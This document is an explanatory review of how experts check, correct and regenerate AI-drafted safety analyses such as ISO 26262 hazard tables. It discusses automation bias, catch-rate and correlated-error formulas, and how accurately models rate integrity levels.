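# Human Review and Correction of AI-Generated Safety Documents: Field-Level Checking, Plain-Language Corrections and Regeneration

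## Structured artifacts, field-level review and regeneration

Human review of AI-generated safety documents means having an expert check, correct and approve a safety analysis drafted by a language model. A safety analysis records what could go wrong with a product, how much harm would follow and what will prevent it. Most safety analyses are structured artifacts, meaning documents made of named, linked fields, such as hazard tables. An expert can therefore check a draft one field at a time. But an error in one field can spread to the fields that depend on it, so when a reviewer corrects a field, a person or program has to update the dependent fields too. Reviewers may find the errors in a draft or simply approve them, and much of the research examines which happens and why.

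### What the documents contain

Safety work covers medicines as well as engineered systems such as cars, aircraft and power plants. An assessor who receives a report of a suspected side effect records the drug, the event, the time between them and any other plausible cause, then judges how likely it is that the drug caused the event. Safety work now also covers AI models. Their developers write threat models, which describe who or what might cause harm through a model and how, and evaluation criteria, which set in advance what test result would count as a warning. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. Each framework describes how the company plans to manage the risks of more capable models.

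The formats for engineered systems are the oldest and most rigid. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018), a public study for the US road-safety regulator, applies several of them to an ordinary car brake system. One is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which analysts check each function of a system against a list of guidewords for how it might deviate, such as "loss of function", "more than intended" and "not requested". The study applied seven guidewords to 23 brake functions and identified 171 malfunctions, 159 of which could lead to a hazard for the whole vehicle.

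Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upward from the parts. Analysts list how each part or function can fail, then the effect and possible causes of each failure. A complete table also rates how severe the effect is, how often the cause occurs and how likely the existing controls are to detect it. In one row of the brake study, the control module commands too much pressure at the rear wheels. The effect is unintended deceleration, and the possible causes include a short circuit and a fault in the logic that arbitrates between competing braking requests.

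Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the losses that the analysts want to prevent. From a loss, such as a crash, they work down to hazards, the system states that can lead to it, and then to unsafe control actions. A control action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller fails to give it, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or holds it too long or stops it too soon. For each unsafe control action, the analysts write a safety constraint that forbids it and a set of scenarios that explain how it might happen. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. This volume is a large part of why drafting with a language model is attractive.

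Carmakers also need to know how serious each hazard is, so they carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road-vehicle electronics. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test set built from 3,000 industrial cases, gives a typical list of the fields: a description of the driving situation; the hazardous event; the hazard; the persons at risk; ratings for exposure, severity and controllability; an integrity level; a safety goal; and the time the vehicle can tolerate the fault before harm occurs.

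A safety case, unlike these tables, is an argument. Its top claim is that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and its writers break that claim into smaller claims until each rests on evidence such as a test result. It still has fields and links, so if a reviewer strikes out a piece of evidence, every claim above it loses some support.

Many of these documents are intermediate artifacts, from which engineers derive later ones. Becker and colleagues turned nine vehicle-level hazards into eight safety goals, derived 198 functional safety requirements from the goals and their failure analyses, and used all of this to produce examples of tests. A mistake in the hazard list would have carried through to the goals, requirements and test examples.

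### A car that brakes without cause

Suppose a car is driving on a motorway at over 100 km/h in heavy traffic. The driver is not touching the brake pedal and no other system has requested braking, yet the brake control module builds pressure at all four wheels. The car slows violently and the car behind hits it.

ISO 26262 rates such an event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how common the driving situation is, regardless of how often the fault occurs. Driving on a busy motorway is common, so the rating is E4 even if the brakes fail in this way once in a million hours. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and describes whether the people involved, including drivers of nearby vehicles, can avoid the harm by reacting in time. C2 means "normally controllable" and C3 means difficult or impossible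 to control. A model drafting the row might choose S3, E4 and C3.

The integrity level then follows from a lookup table, with no further judgement. The level determines how strict the later engineering must be, from A, the least demanding, to D. Below A stands QM, for "quality management", which means that the standard adds no requirements to the maker's ordinary quality process. The table has 36 cells, and a short rule reproduces it:

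| S + E + C | Integrity level | Cells in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | D | 1 |
| 9 | C | 3 |
| 8 | B | 6 |
| 7 | A | 8 |
| 6 or less | QM | 18 |

The rule holds in every cell of the standard's table, as reproduced by Becker and colleagues. S3, E4 and C3 add up to 10, which gives D, and no other combination does. They also rate unintended deceleration D. If a reviewer corrects C3 to C2, the sum drops to 9 and the level to C. The rule doesn't apply when any rating is zero, because, as Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* explains, such an event drops out of the ISO 26262 process. S3, E4 and C0 add up to 7, which would otherwise suggest level A.

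The arithmetic is easy, but controllability is a judgement about how people will react, and competent engineers disagree about it. For a different hazard in the brake study, unintended acceleration, one analyst rated a high-speed motorway-like situation C2 and another rated it C3, though they agreed on severity and exposure. They never reached consensus, according to a footnote in the published table. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023), a recommended practice from the engineering society, leaves less room for such disputes by offering a method and example results for collision hazards of motion control systems, but it does not remove the need for judgement. Some "errors" in a draft are therefore positions that a second expert might defend rather than plain mistakes, which matters when researchers count how many errors a reviewer caught.

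Models are known to be unreliable on the same rating. Wu and colleagues describe a case in which a car is already slowing from 40 km/h at a junction and a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 metres ahead. The experts rated it S3, E4, C1, which gives level B. A model gave the same severity and exposure ratings but put controllability at C3, apparently because it based that rating on how bad a collision would be and left out the distance available for braking. The difference in that one field raised the result from level B to level D.

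### Draft, review, correction, regeneration

Work on an AI-drafted artifact goes through four steps, though tools differ in how clearly they separate them.

The model first drafts the document by filling in its fields from a description of the system and perhaps some finished artifacts. In the workflow of Raeisdanaei and colleagues, for instance, engineers write the losses and hazards and draw the control structure themselves, and the model uses these to propose unsafe control actions and scenarios.

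An expert then does a field-level review of the draft, accepting, changing or rejecting each field separately instead of approving the whole document with one decision. For the braking row, the expert checks whether S3 is right, then E4, and so on. Suppose the expert has data from driving trials in which most following drivers avoided the collision, and so thinks C3 is too pessimistic.

The reviewer can type C2 into the cell or give a plain-language correction, an instruction in ordinary words that tells the model what to change: "Most drivers behind can brake in time here, so make controllability C2 and update whatever depends on it." Typing is exact but changes only that cell. The instruction can change other fields too and gives the reason for the change, but the model has to work out which fields the reviewer meant. A vaguer instruction, such as "you are too pessimistic about other drivers",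 could refer to one row or fifty.

In the last step, regeneration, the model rewrites a field, a section or the whole document based on the correction. For the braking example, the correct result looks like this:

| Field | Draft | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Busy motorway, over 100 km/h | Same |
| Hazardous event | Car brakes hard without cause; car behind hits it | Same |
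| Severity | S3 | Same |
| Exposure | E4 | Same |
| Controllability | C3 | C2 |
| Reason for the controllability rating | Following drivers cannot react in time | Most following drivers can avoid the collision |
| Integrity level of this row | D | C |
| Safety goal | Prevent unintended deceleration | Same wording |
| Integrity level of the safety goal | D | C, unless another row still gives D |

The reviewer named one field, but the written reason and the integrity level in the same row must also change to match it. A program can compute the level from the table without error. Somebody has to rewrite the reason, because the row would contradict itself if it were rated C2 and its reason still explained why nobody could have stopped in time.

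Further down the chain, the effect of a correction depends on content outside the corrected row. Under ISO 26262, a hazard takes the most severe level it receives in any driving situation, and a safety goal that covers several hazards takes the strictest of their levels. If the table contains a second situation in which sudden braking still rates S3, E4 and C3, such as a wet road, the safety goal stays at D and nothing outside the corrected row changes. If the motorway row was the only one at D, changing its C3 to C2 lowers the goal to C, and some of its requirements fall too. One requirement in the brake study sets diagnostic mechanisms at level B when the part they monitor is level D and at level A when the part is level C, so the correction can also lower the demands on a self-test two documents away.

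A model cannot just replace D with C everywhere below the corrected row, because a requirement may derive from more than one safety goal. Another requirement, for example, is that a loss of the electronic functions must not interfere with the mechanical path between pedal and brakes. Becker and colleagues derive it from two safety goals, both at level D: preventing unintended deceleration and preventing insufficient braking. If the first goal falls to C, the requirement must stay at D because of the second.

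Regeneration can change too little or too much. Under-editing means making the named change but failing to update the content that depends on it, as when one cell is changed to C2 but the next still contains D. Collateral change means altering content that the correction neither named nor required. Suppose the model also lowers exposure from E4 to E3 while rewriting the row. The sum is now 8 and the level becomes B, two steps below the draft instead of the one the reviewer asked for. A program that checks the row against the lookup table would flag the leftover D, but it will pass this row because the values are internally consistent. Detecting the altered exposure requires a field-by-field comparison with the earlier version.

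The amount of text a tool regenerates affects which of these failures is more likely. A tool that rewrites only the corrected cell cannot disturb neighbouring cells, but it leaves any that depend on the correction out of date. Rewriting the entire document lets the model update everything, but it may also alter rows the reviewer has already approved. A better approach is to store the links between fields and reopen only those that depend on the corrected one. This requires the links to be correct, so the tool would need to have recorded both parents of the pedal requirement above.

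### Wrong fields and missing rows

A reviewer can accept something wrong that the AI wrote, such as the C3 in the braking row (a commission error), or fail to notice something the AI left out (an omission error). The terms come from research on cockpit automation, where a commission error meant following a wrong prompt from an automated aid and an omission error meant missing a problem because the aid gave no prompt.

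Field-level review is much better suited to finding a wrong entry than a missing one. The wrong C3 sits in a labelled cell, so a diligent reviewer working through the table will reach it and have a fair chance of objecting. Now suppose the draft covers sudden braking on the motorway and in town but has no row for sudden braking in a wet bend, where the car may leave its lane. The reviewer can check every field, judge each one correctly and mark the table as fully reviewed, yet the analysis would still be incomplete. To find the gap, the reviewer has to set the table aside and ask what it should contain, which is a different task and closer to doing the analysis afresh.

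A field that is filled in but contains too little detail falls between these. Wu and colleagues give an example in which the experts described a car that produces drive force unexpectedly on a downhill urban road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. In the model's version, the car accelerates on a straight urban road and hits the vehicle in front. This leaves out the slope and the distance, which both affect whether the driver could have stopped. The reviewer at least has a sentence to check, but nothing in it looks wrong.

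The older methods partly guard against omissions. Their guidewords require the analyst to consider each function under each type of deviation, so a skipped combination leaves a gap in a grid. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI drafts. Its STPA tool creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and the model must either fill the slot or explain why it does not apply. This in effect turns possible omission errors into possible commission errors, which seems a good trade because a reviewer can see and dispute a wrong claim of "not applicable".

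But the grid can't cover anything missing from its axes. In the same tool, the model writes the list of losses, the hazards and the control structure freely, and a control action missing from the control structure gets no slots. The brake study suggests another safeguard, which is to run two methods and compare the results. HAZOP produced nine vehicle-level hazards and STPA thirteen. When Becker and colleagues reconciled the lists, they found that HAZOP had contributed a hazard the analysts agreed was distinct, in which a car rolls the wrong way on a slope after its hill-holding function fails. Reviewers would have been unlikely to discover it by carefully inspecting each STPA row.

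### Automation bias and rubber-stamping

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output and discount evidence against it. The concept comes from aviation. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, studied airline-type cockpits with electronic displays and described pilots who used automated cues as a shortcut instead of checking carefully. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a related experiment in which students did a simulated flight task, some with a monitoring aid that failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six on average, while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18. The aided group also followed 3.92 of six wrong prompts, although they knew that their gauges were always accurate and that the aid was not. Although the aid hurt performance when it failed, the aided students still did better over all 100 events,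 with about 89 correct responses against 84.

The participants were students at a simulated control panel, and a safety engineer reviewing a hazard table has more time and expertise. But both have to notice errors in output that is usually right. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) extends the concern to AI in general and warns that the bias can erode a user's ability to control a system meaningfully, even where a human formally has final authority.

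Rubber-stamping is approving output without checking it well enough to find its errors. It often results from automation bias, but it can also result from a lack of time. The brake study contains 159 unsafe control actions, 722 causal factors and 198 requirements, or 1,079 items. At two minutes each, reviewing them once would take about 36 hours. A reviewer with one afternoon will approve most of them unread, however much they trust the AI. A shorter list or more time might help that reviewer check the output, but more trustworthy output or a warning about bias would not.

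Field-level review does not prevent rubber-stamping by itself, since a reviewer can accept every field without thinking. A log in which every field was accepted is consistent with either an excellent draft or a reviewer who read nothing. To tell these apart, researchers need to know how many errors the draft contained, usually by planting them. A planted error is a known mistake inserted into a draft, such as a C3 rating where the experts agreed on C1, or a row deleted from the table. The catch rate is the share of the errors present that the reviewer finds and corrects, so a reviewer who corrects six out of ten has a catch rate of 60%. The count should include deleted rows as well as altered ratings. A test that plants only wrong values measures only commission errors, and its catch rate will overstate the performance of any reviewer who doesn't check for missing content.

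## Formal models of what a reviewer can catch

The quality of a document after review depends on how many errors the draft contained, what share of them the reviewer catches, and how often the reviewer changes something that was right. A short formula combines these quantities for the fields in a draft. Other formal models cover hazards that the draft leaves out and how a person's search might change when an AI has written the first version.

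### Errors left after a field review

Take a draft with n fields, of which a share p are wrong. The reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong fields (the catch rate) and spoils a share f of the correct ones, for instance by lowering a controllability rating that was right. The expected number of errors after the review is

n[p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f]

Suppose a draft has 200 fields, 5% of them are wrong, the catch rate is 60% and the reviewer spoils 1% of correct fields. On average, the reviewer corrects six of the 10 errors, misses four and spoils 1.9 of the 190 correct fields. That leaves 5.9 errors, a reduction of only 41% despite the 60% catch rate.

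Spoiling correct fields matters more as drafts get better. If only 1% of the fields are wrong, the same reviewer starts with 2 errors and ends with about 2.8. Review reduces the number of errors only if pc is greater than (1 − p)f. At a catch rate of 60%, the reviewer must spoil fewer than 3.2% of correct fields when 5% of the draft's fields are wrong, and fewer than 0.6% when 1% are wrong.

It is hard to raise c without also raising f. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a proposal for testing how well people work with AI, treats checking as a signal detection problem. Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's sensitivity, which is their ability to tell wrong statements from right ones, from their general readiness to object. Sensitivity is Φ⁻¹(c) − Φ⁻¹(f), where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. For the reviewer above it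 is about 2.6. If a warning about automation bias made this reviewer readier to object without improving their sensitivity, and the catch rate rose to 80%, the spoiling rate would rise to about 4.1%. The document would then contain 9.8 errors after review, compared with 10 before. A test that counted only caught errors would make the warning look like a success. The proposal therefore includes true but surprising statements alongside the errors and scores how reviewers handle both.

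The extra suspicion could still be worthwhile, because some errors do more harm than others. Wrongly raising a rating from C2 to C3 makes engineers do unnecessary work, while leaving a rating at C1 when it should be C3 may mean that a needed safeguard never gets built. The formula counts each as one error. It also leaves out errors that spread to later documents.

The formula does not count omissions, because a missing row adds no fields to n. If eight hazards were missing from the 200-field draft and the reviewer noticed two of them, the six still missing would raise the number of remaining errors from the formula's 5.9 to 11.9. To include omissions, a model has to start from the hazards in the system instead of the fields in the document.

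### When two searches miss the same hazard

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues that an AI doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful for finding hazards. The paper responds to LabSafety Bench, which tests whether AI models can identify hazards in scientific laboratories. The benchmark's creators judged current models unsafe to deploy because they scored below 70% on hazard identification. Radpour objects that when a person is also looking, a hazard goes undetected only if both miss it. If the person finds 80% of hazards, the AI finds 70% and they miss hazards independently, adding the AI reduces the share missed from 20% to 6% (0.2 × 0.3). The benefit is larger for a tired person on a night shift who finds only half the hazards, since the same AI reduces the share missed from 50% to 15%.

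Radpour's calculation has no term for correlation, so its result holds only if the person and the AI miss hazards independently. Detection rates of 80% for the person and 70% for the AI are compatible with any joint miss rate from 0 to 20%. At 0%, the AI finds every hazard that the person misses, and at 20% it finds none of them. Radpour recognises that correlated errors are the most dangerous case, but expects the correlation to be low when the AI works as a separate check, because AI models do not get tired or develop tunnel vision. That is plausible for lapses of attention, but less convincing for hazards that are difficult to recognise.

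Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, include such a term in a model of AI systems that audit other AI systems. If the two miss rates are a and b and the correlation between misses is ρ, the joint miss rate is

ab + ρ√[a(1 − a)b(1 − b)]

With Radpour's numbers, a correlation of 0.3 raises the joint miss rate from 6% to 11.5%.

Working separately does not remove this correlation, because some hazards are harder for everyone. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, made this point about radiologists and a program that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays. Suppose half the hazards in a system are easy and half are hard. The person misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, while the AI misses 10% and 50%. Their overall miss rates are still 20% and 30%,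 and neither sees the other's work. Together they miss 0.5% of the easy hazards and 17.5% of the hard ones, an average of 9% instead of the 6% expected if their misses were independent. Software engineers found the same problem decades ago, in an experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander recount. In it, 27 programs written independently to one specification failed together far more often than independence predicted.

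People and current AI models also tend to be wrong on the same questions. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared them on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. Panels of three lay raters answered 62.5% correctly, and Anthropic's Sonnet model answered 65.3% correctly. Both were wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with the 13% expected if their errors had been independent.

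Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, also found positively correlated errors when they compared human and AI predictions in forecasting and social science. They prove that a person who is unsure of an AI's accuracy can be certain of gaining from its estimates if those estimates carry at least some known minimum of information and the AI's errors do not tend to go in the same direction as the person's. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only when the AI is accurate enough, or the person inaccurate enough, to make up for the correlation. Telling the AI to look for factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

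Correlation also makes agreement less informative than it seems. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats an AI's agreement as independent confirmation and so double-counts any evidence they share. A safety engineer who chose C3 and becomes more confident on seeing C3 in the draft may be making this mistake, particularly if the engineer and the AI relied on the same published example.

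Radpour's 6% also assumes that the person acts on every correct warning, which Radpour acknowledges may not happen. If the person accepted only 70% of the hazards that they had missed and the AI had found, the joint miss rate would be 10.2%. The calculation suits lists better than ratings, because two lists of hazards can be merged, but if the person's rating is C2 and the AI's is C3, somebody has to choose between them.

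*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of a procedure in which a person and an AI judge separately and a second person breaks ties. If people are right 80% of the time, the AI is right 70% of the time and all errors are independent, the result is right 86.4% of the time. A tie-breaker who always recognised the right answer would raise this to 94%. Real tie-breakers, who did not see the AI's answer, avoided its error in only 47% of the disputes where the AI was wrong, which again suggests that some cases mislead both people and machines.

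### A reviewer who sees the draft first

Radpour assumes that the person searches just as well with an AI as without one. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, disputes this for safety engineering. The title refers to how an AI's draft narrows the range of hazards a reviewer considers, so that the reviewer also misses what the draft omits. Siddique expects the omissions to be worst where the work needs operational experience, judgement and an understanding of context, and less serious where it needs knowledge of standards. For a robot that cares for elderly people at home, a draft might cover collisions and mechanical failures but miss how someone with dementia could respond to a warning light. A reviewer who starts from that draft may then think mainly about the hazards it covers.

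Siddique describes four mechanisms and gives each a number for the share of the reviewer's ability that survives it:

| Mechanism | What happens | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | Hazards that do not fit the draft's categories become harder to think of | 80% |
| Attention allocation | Checking the AI's entries takes 70% of the effort, which leaves 30% for finding what it missed | 30% |
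| Confidence asymmetry | The reviewer doubts, and sometimes drops, a hazard because the AI did not list it | 70% |
| Time compression | Managers see the AI finish a draft in minutes and shorten the schedule | 60% |

Siddique multiplies these factors together, which leaves about 10% of the reviewer's ability. A reviewer who would find 85% of all safety issues when working alone finds only 8.6% of the issues the AI missed.

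The paper then compares four ways of organising the work:

- In **serial dependency**, the AI writes the analysis and people review it. All four mechanisms apply. Siddique regards this as the default in current practice.
- In **independent analysis**, people and the AI analyse the system separately, and a lead analyst merges the results.
- In **tool augmentation**, people do all the safety reasoning and the AI formats documents, fills templates and checks cross-references.
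- In **human-initiated exploration**, a person completes an analysis and then asks the AI what is missing.

The formulas below give the expected share of safety issues found. H is the share one person finds alone (85%), A is the share the AI finds alone (65%), k is the number of analysts, and m is the combined multiplier (about 0.10).

| Structure | Share of issues found | Siddique's result |
|---|---|---|
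| Serial dependency | A + (1 − A)[1 − (1 − mH)^k] | 68% |
| Independent analysis | 1 − ρu − (1 − ρ)(1 − H)^k(1 − A) | 88% |
| Tool augmentation | H(1 − εδ) | 84% |
| Human-initiated exploration | H + (1 − H)gvA | 90% |

In the serial formula, the team keeps everything the AI found and adds any issues the reviewers find among those it missed. The independent formula accounts for blind spots that everyone shares. Siddique sets the weight of these blind spots, ρ, at 0.3 and the chance that they hide an issue, u, at 0.4, so the team misses 12% of issues no matter how many analysts it has.

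For tool augmentation, ε (3%) is the chance that the work given to the AI unintentionally includes safety reasoning, and δ (50%) is the share of issues affected when it does. For human-initiated exploration, g (70%) is the share of the AI's correct suggestions that the person accepts, and v (also 70%) is the share of its ability that the AI keeps after seeing the person's analysis, since the AI can be anchored too.

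The baseline for a person working alone is 85%. Serial dependency lowers it by 17 percentage points, and human-initiated exploration raises it by 5. Siddique concludes that how the work is arranged matters more than which tool is used, and that regulators and companies should qualify whole workflows as well as tools.

### Recalculating the comparison

Siddique states that the values behind these percentages are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering, so the percentages are not estimates of what happens in safety teams. The attention multiplier has the largest effect. When Siddique adds the mechanisms one at a time, scope framing lowers the serial result from 95% to 89%, attention allocation then lowers it to 72%, and the other two lower it to 68%. For the attention multiplier, Siddique assumes that a reviewer with 30% of the search time finds 30% as much. But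 people probably find the more obvious hazards early in a search, so a reviewer with 30% of the time would probably find more than 30% as much.

The comparison also uses different numbers of people. The 68% for serial dependency comes from one reviewer, and the 88% for independent analysis comes from three analysts. The same formulas with equal numbers give:

| | One analyst | Three analysts |
|---|---|---|
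| Serial dependency | 68.0% | 73.2% |
| Independent analysis | 84.3% | 87.9% |
| Independent formula with the AI removed | 77.5% | 87.8% |

Independent analysis is still ahead by about 15 points. But with one analyst it falls just below the 85% baseline, so its advantage over that baseline came from the extra people. With three analysts, the AI adds only a tenth of a point. The bottom row also shows that one person without an AI finds 77.5% of issues under the independent formula, because of the shared blind spots. This doesn't match Siddique's baseline, which is a person who finds 85% and has no such blind spots.

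Siddique also applies time pressure only to the serial structure and shared blind spots only to the independent one. Applying both factors to both structures, with one analyst, gives 65.6% for serial dependency and 76.0% for independent analysis. The gap shrinks to about 10 points but cannot disappear, because the serial calculation is then the independent one with the human's ability multiplied by a number below one. Siddique therefore assumes that seeing the draft first does harm. The formulas only calculate the size of that harm from the chosen multipliers, so they are not evidence that it occurs.

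The result for human-initiated exploration depends even more on how the model treats time. Siddique defines this structure as one in which time pressure affects the initial human analysis, but the formula omits that effect. If the person gets 60% of the normal time, as in the serial case, the result drops from 90% to 66.6%, slightly below the result for serial dependency. A company that has its engineers work first but shortens their schedule may therefore gain little from the change of order.

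Serial dependency matches a person working alone once the AI finds at least about 84% of issues, not the 74% that Siddique reports. The paper's own formula for this threshold is H(1 − m)/(1 − mH), which gives 0.764/0.914, or about 0.84, when H is 0.85 and m is 0.1008. An AI that found 74% would bring the serial total to only 76%. The corrected figure strengthens Siddique's warning, since the AI would have to find almost as much as the human before this kind of review matched a person working alone. The section on tool augmentation has a smaller error, where a boundary error rate of 15% should give 79% instead of the printed 80%.

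Finally, the serial formula assumes that reviewers verify the AI's draft perfectly and keep every real hazard in it, and it does not count false hazards or wrong ratings against the result. It therefore covers only omission errors. Because the residual-error formula for fields covers only commission errors, a full account of a reviewed hazard table would need both formulas.

### The chance of finding what the AI missed

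Radpour appears to show that an imperfect AI makes people safer, and Siddique that it can make their work worse. But both calculations have the same form. If x is the chance that the person finds a hazard that the AI missed, the share found by the two together is

A + (1 − A)x

Radpour sets A at 70% and x at 80%, which gives 94%. In Siddique's serial case, A is 65% and x is 8.6%, which gives 68%. The AIs are about equally good, so nearly all the disagreement is about x. Radpour uses the person's ordinary detection rate for x, while Siddique thinks this rate falls sharply when the person reads the AI's draft first.

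Under this formula, a reviewer working with the AI catches more than one working alone if x, the share of the AI's misses that the reviewer finds, is greater than (H − A)/(1 − A). This threshold is 57% with Siddique's detection rates and 33% with Radpour's.

Overall accuracy can hold nearly steady or even rise while x falls. When Shi and colleagues gave raters three candidate answers written by Sonnet, the panels' overall accuracy fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%, but their accuracy on questions that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. A gain of 7.3 points on the questions that Sonnet got right offset most of that loss. In another form of assistance, Google's Gemini split each question into parts and mostly filled in the answers. This raised overall accuracy to 64.5% but lowered accuracy on Gemini's own errors from 36.2% to 21.8%.

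This supports the direction of the effect Siddique argues for more than its size. Raters with Sonnet's help kept 56% of their ability to be right where the AI was wrong, whereas Siddique assumes 10%. Putting 56% into the serial formula gives about 82%, only 3 points below the baseline. The comparison is rough because the raters were not safety engineers and were answering questions rather than searching for missing hazards. The researchers also did not establish that they had assigned people to the conditions at random, so something other than the assistance may explain part of the fall.

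The detection rates for people working alone are also uncertain. Both Radpour and Siddique assume that a competent person finds at least 80% of issues. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), 21 students derived software safety requirements for a train door, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They identified more of the requirements with STPA than with FMEA or with fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its possible causes. A person's detection rate therefore depends partly on the method, and neither Radpour nor Siddique measured that rate. If a person working alone found only 50% of issues and the AI still found 65%, Siddique's serial structure would find about 67%, well above the person's rate. So the claim that serial review makes analysis worse depends on people being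 considerably better than the AI. That may be true of a specialist reviewing a familiar system but false of a junior engineer reviewing an unfamiliar one, and it becomes less likely as models improve.

### From the formulas to a real review

Models like these are more useful for comparing changes to a review process than for predicting its quality. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with invented but realistic numbers for breast X-rays. Their formula uses one failure rate for the reader when the program correctly marks a cancer and another when it misses one. In their example, 90% of cancers are easy to see and 10% are difficult, and the reader and program together miss 18.9% of all cancers. Cutting the program's misses on easy cancers to a tenth lowers this only to 18.7%, because readers usually notice those cancers anyway. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%.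 For a developer of hazard-drafting tools, this suggests working on the hazards that reviewers are least likely to add themselves, even if that barely improves the tool's average score.

Strigini and colleagues caution that such predictions are safest for small changes. If a tool becomes much more reliable, reviewers may trust it more and check it less, and the old rates would then no longer apply. In the formula for field review, for example, a fall in p could also lower c.

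Nobody knows how many hazards a real system has, so a team cannot calculate what share of them it found. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations, partly solves this problem. When two people search separately, the more their lists overlap, the fewer hazards probably remain to be found. The simplest estimate of the total number of hazards is the product of the two lists' lengths divided by the number of hazards on both.

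This estimate also assumes that the person and the AI find hazards independently. Suppose there are 100 hazards in the earlier example of easy and hard hazards. The person finds 80, the AI finds 70 and 59 appear on both lists, so together they find 91. The estimated total is 80 × 70 / 59, or about 95, which implies that 4 hazards remain when 9 do. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports a similar bias in practice. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the tested models was accurate enough, and they substantially underestimated the number of defects. One engineer and one AI draft count as only two inspectors. Experiments with planted errors avoid this problem.

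## Expert scoring of AI-drafted safety analyses

How much a reviewer has to correct depends on the share of fields in a draft that are wrong, and error rates vary greatly from field to field. In the largest recent test, models named the people at risk almost perfectly but usually got the integrity level wrong. Researchers measure such errors either by asking experts to grade a draft or by comparing it with an existing expert analysis. Comparison is easier to repeat on new models, but it counts any departure from the experts' version as an error, even one that another expert would accept.

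### Ratings

The largest test uses SAFARI, the set of 3,000 automotive cases. Wu and colleagues took the cases from workshops in which certified safety engineers had analysed a single malfunction, unrequested drive force from the car. The cases differ in road, weather, speeds and other traffic. Two engineers reviewed each case, and a senior engineer settled their disagreements. Wu and colleagues then tested nine models on 1,000 of the cases, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model saw three worked examples and answered once directly and once after writing out its reasoning, for a total of 18 set-ups.

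When answering directly, GPT-5.5 gave the right integrity level in 41.5% of cases, and the weakest model did so in 13.2%. If a reviewer corrected 60% of GPT-5.5's wrong levels and made 1% of the right ones wrong, about 24 of every 100 rows would have the wrong level after review. These are the reviewer rates used earlier to illustrate the residual-error formula.

Accuracy can also overstate a model's performance here, because the cases are skewed towards QM and a model that often answers QM will often be right. Wu and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1, which gives every level equal weight, however rare, and has a maximum of 1. For comparison, they wrote a simple rule for each rating that uses only a few facts about the scenario.

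| Field | Best model's score | Simple rule's score | Set-ups that scored below the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 | 0 of 18 |
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 | 12 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 | 13 of 18 |
| Integrity level | 0.261 | 0.171 | 5 of 18 |

The controllability rule gives C2 if the car has no driver or the other road user is within a preset safe distance, and C0 otherwise. It never gives C1 or C3, so it is too crude for rating controllability in practice, but it still outscored 13 of the 18 set-ups. This suggests that most of the models made little use of the details that decide the rating.

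Wu and colleagues also read a sample of the errors by hand and found two recurring failures, one of which was misjudged controllability. In the junction case described earlier, where a C3 in place of C1 moved the result from B to D, the model rated the hazard too high. In many other errors, the models rated the hazard too low. When they answered directly, they assigned QM to 14.9% of the cases that the experts had placed at A, B or C. When they wrote out their reasoning first, this rose to 41.0%. For level C, the highest in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. If a reviewer approves one of these rows, the analysis omits the safety requirements that the hazard should have produced.

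The most accurate set-up, at 53.3%, was a model that reasoned before answering, and a tendency to answer QM would help explain its score. A company that chose a drafting tool by accuracy alone could pick one that errs in the more dangerous direction.

Experts in consumer products were also unimpressed by a model's ratings. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams had ChatGPT 3.5 write failure mode and effects analyses for everyday products such as fire extinguishers, hammers and window blinds. Thirteen product-safety professionals made 24 assessments of the analyses on a five-point scale from poor to excellent. They rated the completeness of the failure modes good or better in 79% of assessments, compared with 46% for the severity numbers, 35% for the detection numbers and 30% for the likelihood numbers. Collier and colleagues generated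 the drafts in November 2023, although the journal issue is from 2025, so the difference between fields is more informative today than the scores themselves.

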